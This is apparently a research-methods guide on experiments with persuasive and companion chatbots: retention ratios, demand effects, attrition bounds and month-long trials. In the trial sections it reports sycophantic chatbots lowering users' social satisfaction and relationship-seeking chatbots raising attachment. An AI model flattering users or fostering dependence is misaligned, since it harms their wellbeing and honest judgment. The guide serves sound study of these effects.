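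Some experiments only pretend that participants' choices have real stakes. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, invented the charities and products in their experiments. This gives researchers control over what participants know about each option, but participants who suspect the truth are making a hypothetical choice. If a real charity would work just as well, the money saved by inventing one is rarely worth the risk that participants will suspect it is fake.

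Deception can also harm later research. Orne quoted a student who told him that "Psychologists always lie!" De Quidt and colleagues later pointed out that their method fails if participants are so used to second-guessing researchers that they ignore the hints.

Researchers should debrief anyone they have deceived, but the timing poses the same dilemma as in the live study of quarrels. Debriefing before the follow-up weakens the effect and reveals the study's purpose, while waiting until afterward leaves people misled in the meantime.

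A sensible compromise is to correct any potentially harmful falsehood immediately, such as a wrong claim about a medicine, but wait until after the last follow-up to explain the hypothesis. The study then can't measure how long the uncorrected claim would have kept influencing people, but the answer would not justify the risk. The team should send the debriefing to everyone, including people who dropped out, and return any money participants gave to an invented charity.

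### Can a demand effect last for months?

An effect that is still present months later is good evidence against simple politeness, though it doesn't rule out every demand effect. Someone who exaggerated her interest in saving to be nice to the researchers has little reason to keep it up once the study is over. The evidence is strongest when the later outcome is an action that requires a sacrifice and that the researchers observe without contacting anyone, such as monthly saving in bank records. Few people would cut their spending for months to please researchers they never hear from.

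Most follow-ups, however, are surveys from the same team with the same questions. The invitation reminds people of the study, and anyone who guessed its purpose the first time can act on that guess again. The follow-up can therefore create a new demand effect even if the first one faded within the two months.

People may also repeat an earlier answer to seem consistent. A man who rated the importance of saving at 80 after the chat may say 80 again later, even if his real view has gone back to 60. Mummolo and Peterson describe a study of political messages in which Druckman and Leeper avoided this problem by asking a key question only in the final survey.

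The savings team could measure the problem by having a random half of each group skip the rating after the chat. Suppose that two months later, the chatbot's effect is 6 points among people who gave that rating and 4 among those who skipped it. The 2-point difference could come from people wanting to match their earlier rating, although giving the rating may also have strengthened their views. The 4 points can't come from a wish to match a rating after the chat, because those people never gave one. A rating given before the chat can shrink the measured effect, because people who want to match it will change their answers less.

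People may also want to stick to what they told the chatbot. If a woman says in the chat that she will save £50 a month and then does so because she said it, the chatbot has influenced her, and customers might well behave the same way. Her saving is a demand effect only if she keeps her promise to please the researchers.

A demand effect can start a lasting change. A participant might set up an automatic transfer to please the researchers and then forget about it. Her bank records would show real saving months later, but a customer outside the study might never have set up the transfer. An effect that fades also isn't necessarily a demand effect. In the voter study, about a third of the effect remained after a month, and the rest could have faded because people forgot the arguments or heard new ones from the campaigns.

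The team could test the persistence argument by giving the "more" and "less" hints only in the first session and comparing bank records two months later. If people who read "more" are still saving more than people who read "less", a demand effect has lasted. If the two groups save about the same and the interval around the difference is narrow, the argument is much better supported for savings.

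## Following participants up to see how long an effect lasts

Only a few studies have followed people up after a single conversation with an AI, and their results differ widely. In one, the effect was about as large after two months as on the first day. In another, about a seventh of the effect remained after ten months. Researchers can compare such results using the retention ratio, the treatment effect at follow-up divided by the effect right after the interaction. If the savings chatbot's effect on people's ratings of the importance of saving is 8 points right after the conversation and 2 points after a month, the retention ratio is 2/8, or 25%.

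### Choosing the dates

The last follow-up should come when the effect would matter. For a chatbot that argues for a candidate, this is just before the election. For the savings chatbot, it has to come after at least one payday, because people paid monthly have little chance within a week to change how much they save. A company that cares about saving over a year will learn little from a two-week follow-up, however many people return.

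Earlier follow-ups show how quickly the effect fades. People who answer minutes after a chat still have its arguments fresh in their minds, so a survey about a week later is a better first test of what will last. The savings team could plan follow-ups after one week, one month and six months.

Surveying everyone on all three dates gives the most precise estimate of how the effect fades, because the team can track the same people over time. But each survey reminds people of the subject and gives them another answer to stay consistent with. The team could instead randomly assign each person one date. With 3,000 participants, it would hear from up to 1,000 people on each date, none of whom had answered an earlier follow-up.

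Researchers should invite every group back the same length of time after its first session. In their study of AI and expert human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone back in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation for people in the first two experiments but five months for those in the third. Inviting everyone at the same time is convenient, but makes it hard to tell whether a difference between experiments comes from the delay or from the experiments themselves.

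### Computing the retention ratio

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had UK adults discuss political issues with AI models that tried to persuade them. Right after the conversation, GPT-4o had raised agreement with its position by 8.80 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. A month later, the effect was 3.17 points, a retention ratio of 36%. In a second set of conversations, on a wider range of issues, the effect fell from 8.99 points to 3.75, a ratio of 42%.

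Both effects in each ratio come from the people who answered both times. Suppose a chatbot has an immediate effect of 8 points among everyone but only 6 among those who later return, because the people it persuaded most tend to drop out. If the effect at follow-up is 3 points, the correct ratio for the people who returned is 3/6, or 50%. Dividing by the effect among everyone would give 38% and make the effect seem to fade faster than it did.

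The ratio also needs a confidence interval, because both of its parts are estimates. In the first set of conversations, the standard errors were 0.39 points right after the chat and 0.52 points a month later. An approximate standard error for the ratio is

0.36 × √[(0.52/3.17)² + (0.39/8.80)²] ≈ 0.06,

which gives a 95% interval from about 24% to 48%. This formula treats the two errors as independent, although they come from the same people. A better method, called the bootstrap, draws thousands of random samples from the participants, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the ratio for each.

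Ratios become unreliable when the immediate effect is small. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 US election and surveyed people again more than a month later. Right after the chat, people who had talked with the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for her than people who had talked with the pro-Trump one, and the difference was 3.0 points at follow-up. The corresponding difference for voting for Trump fell from 2.2 points to 0.04.

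The intervals at follow-up were too wide to show that the two effects, which came from the same conversations, faded differently. They ran from 0.4 to 5.5 points for Harris and from −2.6 to 2.6 for Trump, although the point estimates imply that 97% of the Harris effect lasted and only 2% of the Trump effect. A report should therefore give both effects in points, with their intervals, alongside any ratio.

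### Where the figure of one third comes from

The voter study is better known for finding that about a third of the effect on candidate preference lasted. Lin and colleagues got this figure by testing whether people who changed more right after the chat were also further from their original rating a month later. Each extra point of immediate change went with 0.34 points of change at follow-up. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study, cites this as evidence that the shifts were not just volatile, but the figure doesn't come from comparing the randomly assigned groups at follow-up.

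They preferred to compare each person's two changes because this method is more sensitive. They simulated 400 combinations of sample size, effect size and fading, and part of the effect lasted in every one. Their preferred method gave a significant result in 85% of the combinations, while comparing the groups at follow-up did so in 41%.

The more sensitive method has a serious weakness, because the researchers randomly assigned the chatbot but not how much each person changed. A woman whose support for a candidate is usually about 60 might carelessly answer 55 before the chat, then 60 after it and 60 a month later. The method would count this as a 5-point change that lasted completely, even if the chatbot had no effect on her.

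Lin and colleagues adjusted for the first rating, which only partly solves the problem. Among people who answer 55 at first, those whose usual view is higher will tend to give higher ratings both right after the chat and a month later. If careless errors varied as much between people as the chatbot's real effects did, the method would estimate that about a third of the effect had lasted even if none had. This could not show up in the simulations because they included no such errors in the first two ratings.

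Comparing the randomly assigned groups gave a retention ratio of 26%, but the effect at follow-up was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The true ratio could plausibly be zero or more than half. A reliable estimate requires enough participants to detect the faded effect by comparing the groups directly.

### The main results side by side

The most durable effect comes from research on conspiracy theories. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports an experiment in which 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory talked with GPT-4 Turbo, which gave them evidence against it. Belief fell by about 20%, and the researchers write, in a passage quoted by Nieman Lab, that the effect "persisted undiminished for at least 2 months".

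| Study and conversation | Follow-up | Effect right after | Effect at follow-up | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues: AI argues against a conspiracy theory | 2 months | Belief about 20% lower | Reported as undiminished | About all |
| Lin and colleagues: AI argues for a US candidate | Over 1 month | About 2 to 4 points | Not distinguishable from zero when comparing groups | 26% or 34%, depending on the method |
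| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025: GPT-4o argues about politics, first set | 1 month | 8.8 points | 3.2 points (2.1 to 4.2) | 36% |
| The same, second set | 1 month | 9.0 points | 3.8 points (2.9 to 4.6) | 42% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026: AI argues about politics | 10 months (median) | 12.9 points | 1.9 points (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
| The same, human persuaders | 10 months (median) | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |

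The conspiracy figure is a percentage of people's initial belief, and the others are points on a 100-point scale, so only the last column allows a rough comparison. The range for US voters comes from Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, which reports that Harris voters moved almost 4 points toward Trump and Trump voters 2.3 points toward Harris.

The ten-month study is by far the longest of these, and 2,782 people returned for the follow-up, about 69% of those who had discussed politics. The researchers did not preregister the follow-up. AI was still more persuasive than the human persuaders, but its lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. AI retained 14% of its immediate effect and the human persuaders retained 5%, but that difference is too uncertain to interpret. Dividing each end of the follow-up intervals by the immediate effect gives a range of about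 3% to 26% for AI and from below zero to 26% for the human persuaders.

In the same study's Save the Children experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect about 4.5 months later, when people decided how much of a new £1 bonus to give. The charity kept the money people had given the first time, so an effect on willingness to give can disappear while its consequences remain. But the result doesn't show that willingness had returned fully to normal. AI's lead over the canvassers fell from 14.7 points of the bonus to 1.4 at follow-up (interval −2.2 to 5.0), so about a third of the lead could have remained.

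### Why one follow-up cannot predict the next

Suppose a developer knows only that 42% of an effect was left after one month and assumes that 42% of the remainder survives each following month. The developer would then predict that about 18% (0.42 × 0.42) of the effect is left after two months and under 0.02% (0.42¹⁰) after ten. If 36% had been left after one month, the prediction for ten months would be under 0.004%.

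At that rate, the 12.9-point effect in the ten-month study would have shrunk to about 0.002 points. The researchers measured 1.9 points, or about 14% of the original effect. Even the bottom of the interval, 0.4 points, is more than a hundred times the prediction. If the effect shrank at a constant rate, 82% of it would have to survive each month to leave 14% after ten months. That is about twice the share that survived the first month in the 2025 study.

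The two studies used different AI models and different participants, so their results may not lie on the same curve. Still, these effects most likely fade quickly at first and then more slowly. Many curves have that shape, and the table below shows three that leave 40% of the effect after one month.

| How the effect fades | Left after 3 months | Left after 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| The same share survives each month | 6% | 0.01% |
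| Fading keeps slowing down | 16% | 4% |
| 14% never fades and the rest fades at a constant rate | 16% | 14% |

(The second row uses the formula (1 + *t*)^−1.32, where *t* is the number of months.) A follow-up at three months could distinguish the first curve from the others but wouldn't help choose between the second and third. Both are compatible with the ten-month result because its range is about 3% to 26%.

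If a team can run only one follow-up, it should schedule it for the date that matters for its decision and make no claim about later dates. A developer that measures after a month and assumes the effect will keep fading at a constant rate could wrongly conclude that a chatbot's influence will be gone within the year.

### Why some effects last and others fade

Costello and colleagues suggest that earlier attempts to correct conspiracy beliefs failed because the evidence was not compelling enough or did not address each person's reasons. Tailored evidence could also explain why the effect lasted, since someone who learns that a key claim is false may have no reason to believe it again. But the political chatbots in the 2025 study also gave facts, and most of their effect disappeared within a month. A political opinion usually depends on values as well as facts, so someone who learns that a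 policy costs less than expected may still have other reasons to oppose it.

How long an effect lasts probably also depends on what people hear afterwards. Voters in the US study went back to an election campaign in which both sides were spending money to persuade them. People who had discussed a less prominent conspiracy theory may have heard little more about it.

Earlier research found that attitude changes tend to fade faster when people have evaluated the arguments less thoroughly. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI's long, rapid messages may leave people little time to think of objections, which could make its effects fade faster than those of human persuaders. They found no sign of faster fading, but the uncertainty in both ratios makes this a weak test.

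Interactive conversation doesn't necessarily make an effect last longer. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues also had some people read a 200-word persuasive message written by GPT-4o. Its immediate effect was 6.05 points, almost 3 points less than a conversation's. After a month, the message still had an effect of 3.00 points, compared with 3.17 for the conversation. Similarly, in the HPV vaccine trial, only the official text still affected parents' intentions after 45 days.

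The advantage of conversation over the message shrank considerably in the experiment, so a developer who compared the two only on the first day would overestimate how much conversation adds in the long run. This doesn't establish that the effects of conversations fade at a faster rate. The retention ratio was 50% for the message and 36% for the conversation, but the interval for the message runs from about 23% to 76%. The advantage would also shrink if both effects faded at the same rate, because the larger one would lose more points.

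These explanations are hard to test by comparing studies that differ in topic, model and participants. A team could instead have people discuss either conspiracy theories or policies with the same model, then follow everyone up on the same dates. To test the effect of opposing arguments, the team could send such arguments to a random half of each group a week after the chat. If the chatbot's effect faded much faster in that half, what people hear afterwards would be an important part of the explanation.

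### Small studies that report no fading

Some smaller experiments report effects that stayed the same or grew. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, Mahjabin and Baten (2026) randomly assigned 400 people to a 12-minute guided conversation about intellectual humility, the willingness to accept that one's beliefs could be wrong, or to a chat about an unrelated subject, such as firefighters. The guided conversation raised scores on a 7-point questionnaire by 0.187 points, both immediately and two weeks later. They report a retention ratio of 1.02.

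They describe the effect as persisting "without detectable decay", which is accurate but easy to misread. The 95% interval for the change between the two dates ran from −0.092 to 0.091 points. A loss of 0.09 points would be about half the original effect, so the study can't rule out that the effect fell by about half in two weeks.

To show that an effect has hardly faded, researchers need an equivalence test, which checks whether a change is smaller than a margin they fixed in advance. If the margin were a fifth of the original effect, or 0.037 points, the confidence interval for the change would have to fit between −0.037 and 0.037. The study's interval is about two and a half times as wide as that range, so the study would have needed roughly six times as many people.

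*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a chatbot's effect on people's moral judgments grew over two weeks. First, 53 people rated how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, on a 9-point scale. Each person then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings, and for four others talked with a chatbot about something neutral. Two weeks later, 47 of them rated the scenarios again.

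| Average rating of immorality | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chat | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

In the first row, ratings kept falling after the chat, from 6.98 to 6.81, but they fell by the same amount after the neutral chats, from 5.55 to 5.38. Subtracting the change in the second row from the change in the first gives an effect of 0.47 points both right after the chat and two weeks later. The effect appears to grow only if we look at ratings after the persuasive chats alone.

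When the chatbot argued for stricter judgments, the average rating rose further, from 4.44 to 4.67, but this result comes from only 26 people and the increase was not statistically significant. Teng and colleagues base their claim of growth on larger standardized effects at follow-up, but they found no significant change between the two later ratings in either direction.

Another difficulty is that the chatbot argued for leniency when someone's first rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below. Some of those first ratings would have been unusually high or low by chance and would have moved back toward the middle even without the chatbot. Teng and colleagues report checks that ruled this out as the explanation. Choosing the direction at random would have avoided the problem.

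*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) compares how much a chatbot's influence faded in two groups of about 60 people each. One group talked with a chatbot that favored following moral rules, the other with one that favored the best overall consequences. After two weeks, the effect had weakened significantly in the first group (*p* = 0.017) but not in the second (*p* = 0.116). This doesn't show that the second effect was more durable, because a significant result and a nonsignificant one can differ by chance alone. To show that, the researchers would have to test the difference between the two changes directly.

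### When people do not come back

Some participants never answer the follow-up. If both groups lose the same share and kinds of people, the comparison stays fair but becomes less precise. Differential attrition, where the groups differ in how many or what kinds of people they lose, can make the comparison unfair.

Suppose the savings study has 1,000 people in each group and relies on a follow-up survey instead of bank records. In the chatbot group, 800 people answer the survey and 320, or 40%, say they have saved. In the control group, 760 answer and 228, or 30%, say they have. The estimated effect is 10 percentage points. But the chatbot group has 40 extra respondents, who may have answered only because they liked the chatbot and may be unusually keen savers.

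Trimming bounds, also called Lee bounds, show how much those 40 people could matter.

1. Work out what share of the larger group is extra. Here it is (80 − 76)/80, or 5% of those who returned in the chatbot group, which is 40 people.
2. For the lower bound, assume that all 40 were savers and remove them. This leaves 280 savers out of 760, or 36.8%, so the effect is 6.8 points.
3. For the upper bound, put them back and remove 40 people who did not save. This leaves 320 savers out of 760, or 42.1%, so the effect is 12.1 points.

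With an outcome such as a 0 to 100 rating, the team would remove the 5% with the highest scores for one bound and the 5% with the lowest for the other. Each bound also has sampling error, and allowing for it widens the range in the savings example to at least 2 to 17 points, which still excludes zero.

The bounds widen quickly as the difference in return rates grows. If only 60% of the control group returned, and 30% of those were saving, the team would have to remove a quarter of those who returned in the chatbot group. The bounds would then run from −10 to 23 percentage points, and the study could not show whether the chatbot increased or reduced saving.

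The method assumes that the chatbot made some people more likely to return and nobody less likely. That may be false if some people come back because they enjoyed the chat while others stay away because they regret taking its advice. If these effects cancel out, return rates will be equal and the method will remove nobody, even though the groups no longer contain the same kinds of people. The team should therefore also compare the returning participants' initial savings, age and first answers between groups. The bounds apply only to people who would return whichever group they were in.

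In the ten-month study, return rates did not differ between the AI and human groups, and AI's advantage held up when Hackenburg and colleagues applied bounds and gave more weight to the kinds of people less likely to return. In the study by Lin and colleagues, about 16% of participants did not return. The researchers assumed that these people had reverted fully to their original views, which lowered the estimated share of the effect that lasted from 34% to 25%.

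When researchers claim that an effect lasts, it is cautious to assume that participants who missed the follow-up went back to their original views. This assumption is wrong for a study of harm, because the people a chatbot harmed most may be the least willing to return. A developer who wants to show that a chatbot is safe should also calculate the result with some of the missing participants counted as harmed, and report how many would have to be counted that way to change the conclusion.

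Preventing attrition is better than correcting for it. The savings team can pay participants well for the follow-up, keep it short and ask them for a second way to reach them. It should send the same reminders to every group, because trying harder to find people in one group would create differential attrition.

### What happens between the surveys

After the first session, participants read the news, talk with friends and ask other AI systems about the same subject. A company wants to measure some of the fading this causes, because its customers will do the same things. But that fading makes the follow-up a poor test of whether participants would have kept their new views if they had heard nothing more.

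Suppose 30% of the control group later discusses saving with ChatGPT, and this raises those participants' ratings by 6 points. The control group's average then rises by 1.8 points. If the savings chatbot has a lasting effect of 5 points and its users gain nothing more from ChatGPT, the measured effect at follow-up will be only 3.2 points. This is the correct estimate of how much difference it makes to offer the chatbot to people who already have ChatGPT, but it underestimates how much AI advice as a whole affects saving.

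The first conversation can also lead to more AI use. If 40% of the chatbot group later asks an AI about money, compared with 25% of the control group, part of the effect at follow-up may come from those later conversations. The treatment led to the additional conversations, so their influence is part of its total effect, but the team should not describe the result as the lasting effect of the first conversation alone.

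The team should ask everyone at follow-up how often they have used AI since the first session and whether they discussed the subject with it. The main analysis should include everyone who returned, in the group they were first assigned to, and report later AI use as a separate outcome. Excluding people who used AI after the first session would undo the random assignment, because those who stay away from AI after a good experience with the savings chatbot may be quite different from those who stay away after a chat about hobbies.

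Follow-up results can also be distorted when participants take part in later experiments from the same research. In the ten-month study, 4,055 people held 16,088 conversations about politics, or about four each. Each conversation within an experiment was about a different issue, but some people discussed the same issue again in another experiment. If someone from the control group later discusses their issue with a persuasive AI, they can no longer serve as an untreated comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues checked how repeated participation affected their results. A new study can avoid most of this problem by excluding people who took part in earlier ones and by keeping its control group away from persuasive chats until the last follow-up.

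## Trials in which people use AI repeatedly for weeks

People's first reaction to a chatbot can poorly predict how they will feel about it a month later. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* describes a trial in which 2,028 UK adults talked with a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. Hannah Kirk and colleagues randomly varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship with the user. After the first chat, people rated the warm, relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the cold ones. By the twentieth chat, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because people had tired a little of the warm chatbots and grown to like the cold ones more.

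Both leads come from comparing randomly assigned groups, so the drop is good evidence that repeated use changed the effect.

Three other trials had people use an AI for weeks. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the MIT and OpenAI trial in which heavy users fared worse. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues) includes a three-week trial of sycophancy. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano) compares using the companion chatbot Replika with playing word games.

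| Trial | Use of the AI | What the researchers varied | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | At least 5 minutes a day for 28 days | Text, neutral voice or engaging voice; personal, non-personal or open topics | 981 analyzed |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 12 chats over three weeks | Sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or no AI | 1,364 |
| Kirk and colleagues | 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks | Five levels of warmth; emotional or political topics; memory or none | 2,028 |
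| Guingrich and Graziano | At least 10 minutes a day for 21 days | Replika or word games | 183 |

### Setting the dose

The dose in such a trial depends on how many sessions people have, how long each one lasts and how strongly the AI shows the behavior under test. Kirk and colleagues tested five levels of relationship-seeking, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest). Attachment to the chatbot was highest at +0.5 and lower at +1, so a trial of only the two extremes would have missed the peak. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.28, closer to the peak than to either extreme.

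To find out what repetition adds, researchers also have to vary the number of sessions. Kirk and colleagues ran a second study in which 1,506 people had one session and answered a survey about a month later. After four weeks of chats, people with warm chatbots rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship 5.8 points higher than people with cold ones did. A month after a single chat, the difference was 1.3 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

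Repetition may explain the larger effect, but so may timing. The people with repeated sessions answered right after their last chat, while the others answered a month after theirs. The researchers also didn't randomly assign people to one study or the other. A cleaner design would randomly assign people to one session or twenty, hold everyone's last session on the same day, and follow up on the same dates.

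The sessions in these trials were short. Fang and colleagues' participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the required five, and the heaviest user averaged 28. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who talk with an AI companion for hours.

Letting people choose their own topics comes closest to ordinary use, but people with different chatbots may then talk about different things. In Fang and colleagues' trial, the engaging voice led to more small talk than the neutral one. A menu of topics is a good compromise. Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose from 16 prompts, all about doubtful decisions such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because uncritical support for such decisions could do harm. Limiting the topics this way makes an effect easier to find, but the effect is probably also larger than it would be across everyday conversations.

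Many products remember earlier conversations, so a trial of such a product should leave its memory on. To test the effect of memory, Kirk and colleagues gave half of the chatbots summaries of the participant's previous chats. Participants rated the chatbot's memory at 84 out of 100 with the summaries and 33 without, but most other outcomes barely differed. Ibrahim and colleagues reset the chatbot after every session, and people still felt increasingly understood by it over the three weeks, so memory is evidently not necessary for that feeling to grow. Memory more extensive than the summaries Kirk and colleagues used could still make a difference.

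Researchers also need to check that people do the sessions. OpenAI's system recorded every message in the trial with MIT. Guingrich and Graziano asked for time-stamped screenshots from the start and end of each session, checked them within 12 hours and paid a weekly bonus of up to $10. Their participants averaged 6.6 days a week. Paying people to continue keeps some in the trial who would otherwise have quit, so the trial can estimate what weeks of use do to people, but not how many customers would keep using the product that long.

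### People who stop using the AI

Some participants stop using the AI anyway, and leaving them out of the analysis can badly distort the result. Suppose the savings company asks 1,000 people to talk with its chatbot every day for a month and gives another 1,000 a leaflet. In the chatbot group, 600 people do so all month, and 42% of them save. The other 400 soon stop, and 22% of them save. In the leaflet group, 30% save.

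Comparing the 600 people who kept using the chatbot daily with the leaflet group gives an effect of 12 percentage points, but people who keep up a daily task may be better savers to begin with. An intention-to-treat analysis counts all 1,000 people in the chatbot group. Among them, 252 of the 600 daily users and 88 of the other 400 saved, which makes 340, or 34%. In the leaflet group 30% saved, so the effect of offering the chatbot is 4 percentage points.

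The company may also want to know the effect on people who use the chatbot as intended. If the chatbot had no effect on those who stopped, and nobody in the leaflet group used it, the 4-point difference comes entirely from the 60% who continued. The effect on them is then 4 / 0.60, or about 6.7 points, a little over half of the 12 points from the naive comparison. If those who stopped had already benefited from a few chats, 6.7 points would be too high.

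An intention-to-treat analysis needs outcomes for people who have stopped chatting with the AI. The team should keep inviting them to the surveys and pay for the surveys separately from the chats, so that people can stop one and continue the other.

The MIT and OpenAI researchers enrolled 2,539 people in their trial but analyzed data from only 981, or 39%. They excluded people for reasons such as missing three daily tasks in a row, sending too few messages or completing a survey late. The results therefore describe people who conscientiously talked with ChatGPT for a month, and leave out anyone who quit partway through because the chats made them feel worse.

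Guingrich and Graziano analyzed only the 155 people who finished, as they had planned. Ibrahim and colleagues followed intention-to-treat principles and handled missing answers with a statistical method that assumes people who drop out resemble those who stay and have given similar answers so far. In their trial, 15.7% of people in the chatbot groups missed at least one of the 12 sessions, while 10% of the no-AI group missed a survey. People with no sessions have less to tire of, so giving them a comparable task can help keep dropout rates similar across groups.

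### Heavy and light users

In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who used the chatbot more were lonelier at the end, socialized less and depended more on the chatbot. The differences were small. An increase of one standard deviation in daily use was associated with a loneliness score 0.03 points higher on a scale from 1 to 4 and a dependence score 0.10 points higher on a scale from 1 to 5.

But the participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness could have led to heavier use. Suppose the chatbot has no effect on loneliness, and everyone starts at 2.2 on the scale. In the second week, some people go through a breakup, which raises their loneliness to 3.0 and leads them to talk with the chatbot for 12 minutes a day instead of 5. At the end, the heavy users are 0.8 points lonelier than the light users. Adjusting for loneliness at the start doesn't change this gap, because everyone started at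 the same level.

Adjusting for time spent can bias even a randomized comparison. In Fang and colleagues' trial, people with the engaging voice talked for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, and people with text for 4.4. Someone who talked for 6 minutes was therefore typical of the voice group but unusually keen for the text group, so the two are not comparable. With this adjustment, which Fang and colleagues made in their main models, both voice groups ended up slightly less lonely than the text group, by 0.03 to 0.04 points. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* describes the trial as finding no significant differences between the assigned conditions.

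To measure the effects of heavy use, a team has to assign how much people use the AI. It could randomly assign people to talk to the AI for either 5 or 30 minutes a day, or set a daily limit for a random half of them. Even if many people ignore the instruction, comparing the groups as assigned (an intention-to-treat analysis) remains fair.

### Changes in feelings and preferences

Ibrahim and colleagues found that people who chatted with a sycophantic AI for weeks were less satisfied with their social lives than people who chatted with a neutral one (averages of 5.51 and 5.70 on a 7-point scale, *d* = 0.20). They had listed this outcome as exploratory before the trial, so the result deserves less confidence than a test of a main hypothesis would. The no-AI group did not take the weekly surveys, so the result doesn't show whether either chatbot left people less satisfied than they would have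 been without AI.

Broader measures of well-being hardly changed in any of the randomized comparisons, but some of this evidence is stronger than the rest. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people with warm and cold chatbots differed in emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05, which rules out all but a very small effect of warmth. Guingrich and Graziano found no significant effect of Replika on loneliness or social health, but with fewer than 80 people per group, they had less than an even chance of detecting an effect smaller than a *d* of about 0.3. They could easily have missed an effect as large as the one on social satisfaction.

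In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people assigned to emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to political ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only one session, the politics group had improved and the emotional group had not changed. Emotional conversations may therefore have been less beneficial than political ones rather than harmful, though the comparison with single-session participants was not randomized.

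The trials' results are most consistent on whom people want to turn to next. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the sycophantic one narrowed, by 0.37 points on a 7-point scale, the gap between how inclined people were to seek advice from the AI and how inclined they were to seek it from friends and family. Kirk and colleagues' warm chatbots increased interest in future AI companionship, as did assigning people to emotional topics.

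*AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, by Yaoxi Shi and colleagues, reports a similar result. Its 28-day study is the MIT and OpenAI trial, with the same 981 people, so the paper adds an outcome rather than another trial. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose an AI to discuss personal issues with, and whether they would choose a human. They could say yes to both.

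| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before | After | Would choose a human, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

Willingness to choose AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among people assigned to personal topics and fell by 1.2 points among those assigned to non-personal ones. Both groups used ChatGPT, so a general change in attitudes to AI during that month can't easily explain the difference.

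But before the first chat, 31.6% of the personal group would already have chosen AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. With about 330 people in each group, chance would rarely produce such a gap. One possible cause is the exclusion of 1,558 people after enrollment. If people who disliked confiding in an AI were more likely to quit when they had to do it every day, those left in the personal group would be unusually open to it. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's first answers, which helps, but the people who stayed may also have been more likely to become more open to AI during the trial.

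Shi and colleagues' single-session experiments, which didn't use the OpenAI data, make the finding more credible. After five minutes of sharing an emotional experience with an AI, 70.1% of people said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of people assigned to talk with a stranger. The researchers acknowledge that neither result shows whom people confided in afterwards.

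### Changes in what people do

Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant difference in how much time people said they spent with others (*d* = −0.03), and concluded that the sycophantic chatbot had changed people's perceptions but not their behavior. With about 340 people per group, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly −0.18 to 0.12, so time with others could have fallen by almost as much as satisfaction did.

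Kirk and colleagues observed one action directly. At the end of the month, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them leave or stay to say goodbye to the chatbot. Staying took time and earned nothing extra, but 44% stayed. The odds of staying were about twice as high as after a single session, though the two studies had different participants. The share who stayed was highest with moderately warm chatbots, but it was not clearly higher for warm chatbots overall than for cold ones.

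In the trial, people with warm chatbots said they felt sadder when the week's conversations ended, by 6 points out of 100. This sadness increased over the month in every group, but mainly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose the chatbot. Some of the increase may therefore be a reaction to the end of the study rather than a sign of growing attachment.

Four weeks after their trial, Guingrich and Graziano asked participants whether they had kept doing their daily task. Among the 65 people in each group who replied, 22% of the Replika group had kept using it for at least a while after the study, and 62% of the word-game group had kept playing. Replika was less habit-forming than the games for people paid to try it, but people who seek out a companion themselves may find it harder to give up.

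In these trials, researchers directly observed how people used the AI, such as whether they stayed to say goodbye and how many minutes they spent chatting, but relied on participants' own reports of what they did in the rest of their lives. Kirk and colleagues also had participants talk with the chatbot each week about giving part of a £5 bonus to charity, but left the results for a separate paper.

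### Taking AI away

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 Americans to go without AI for either 14 days or one day. The participants already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. For other AI apps on phones, the researchers relied on participants' own reports.

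Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group (*p* = 0.03). People in the two-week group also reported more frequent in-person contact, by 0.18 standard deviations, and more social support. Some said they had asked relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked an AI. Their emotional state, general well-being and working hours did not clearly change.

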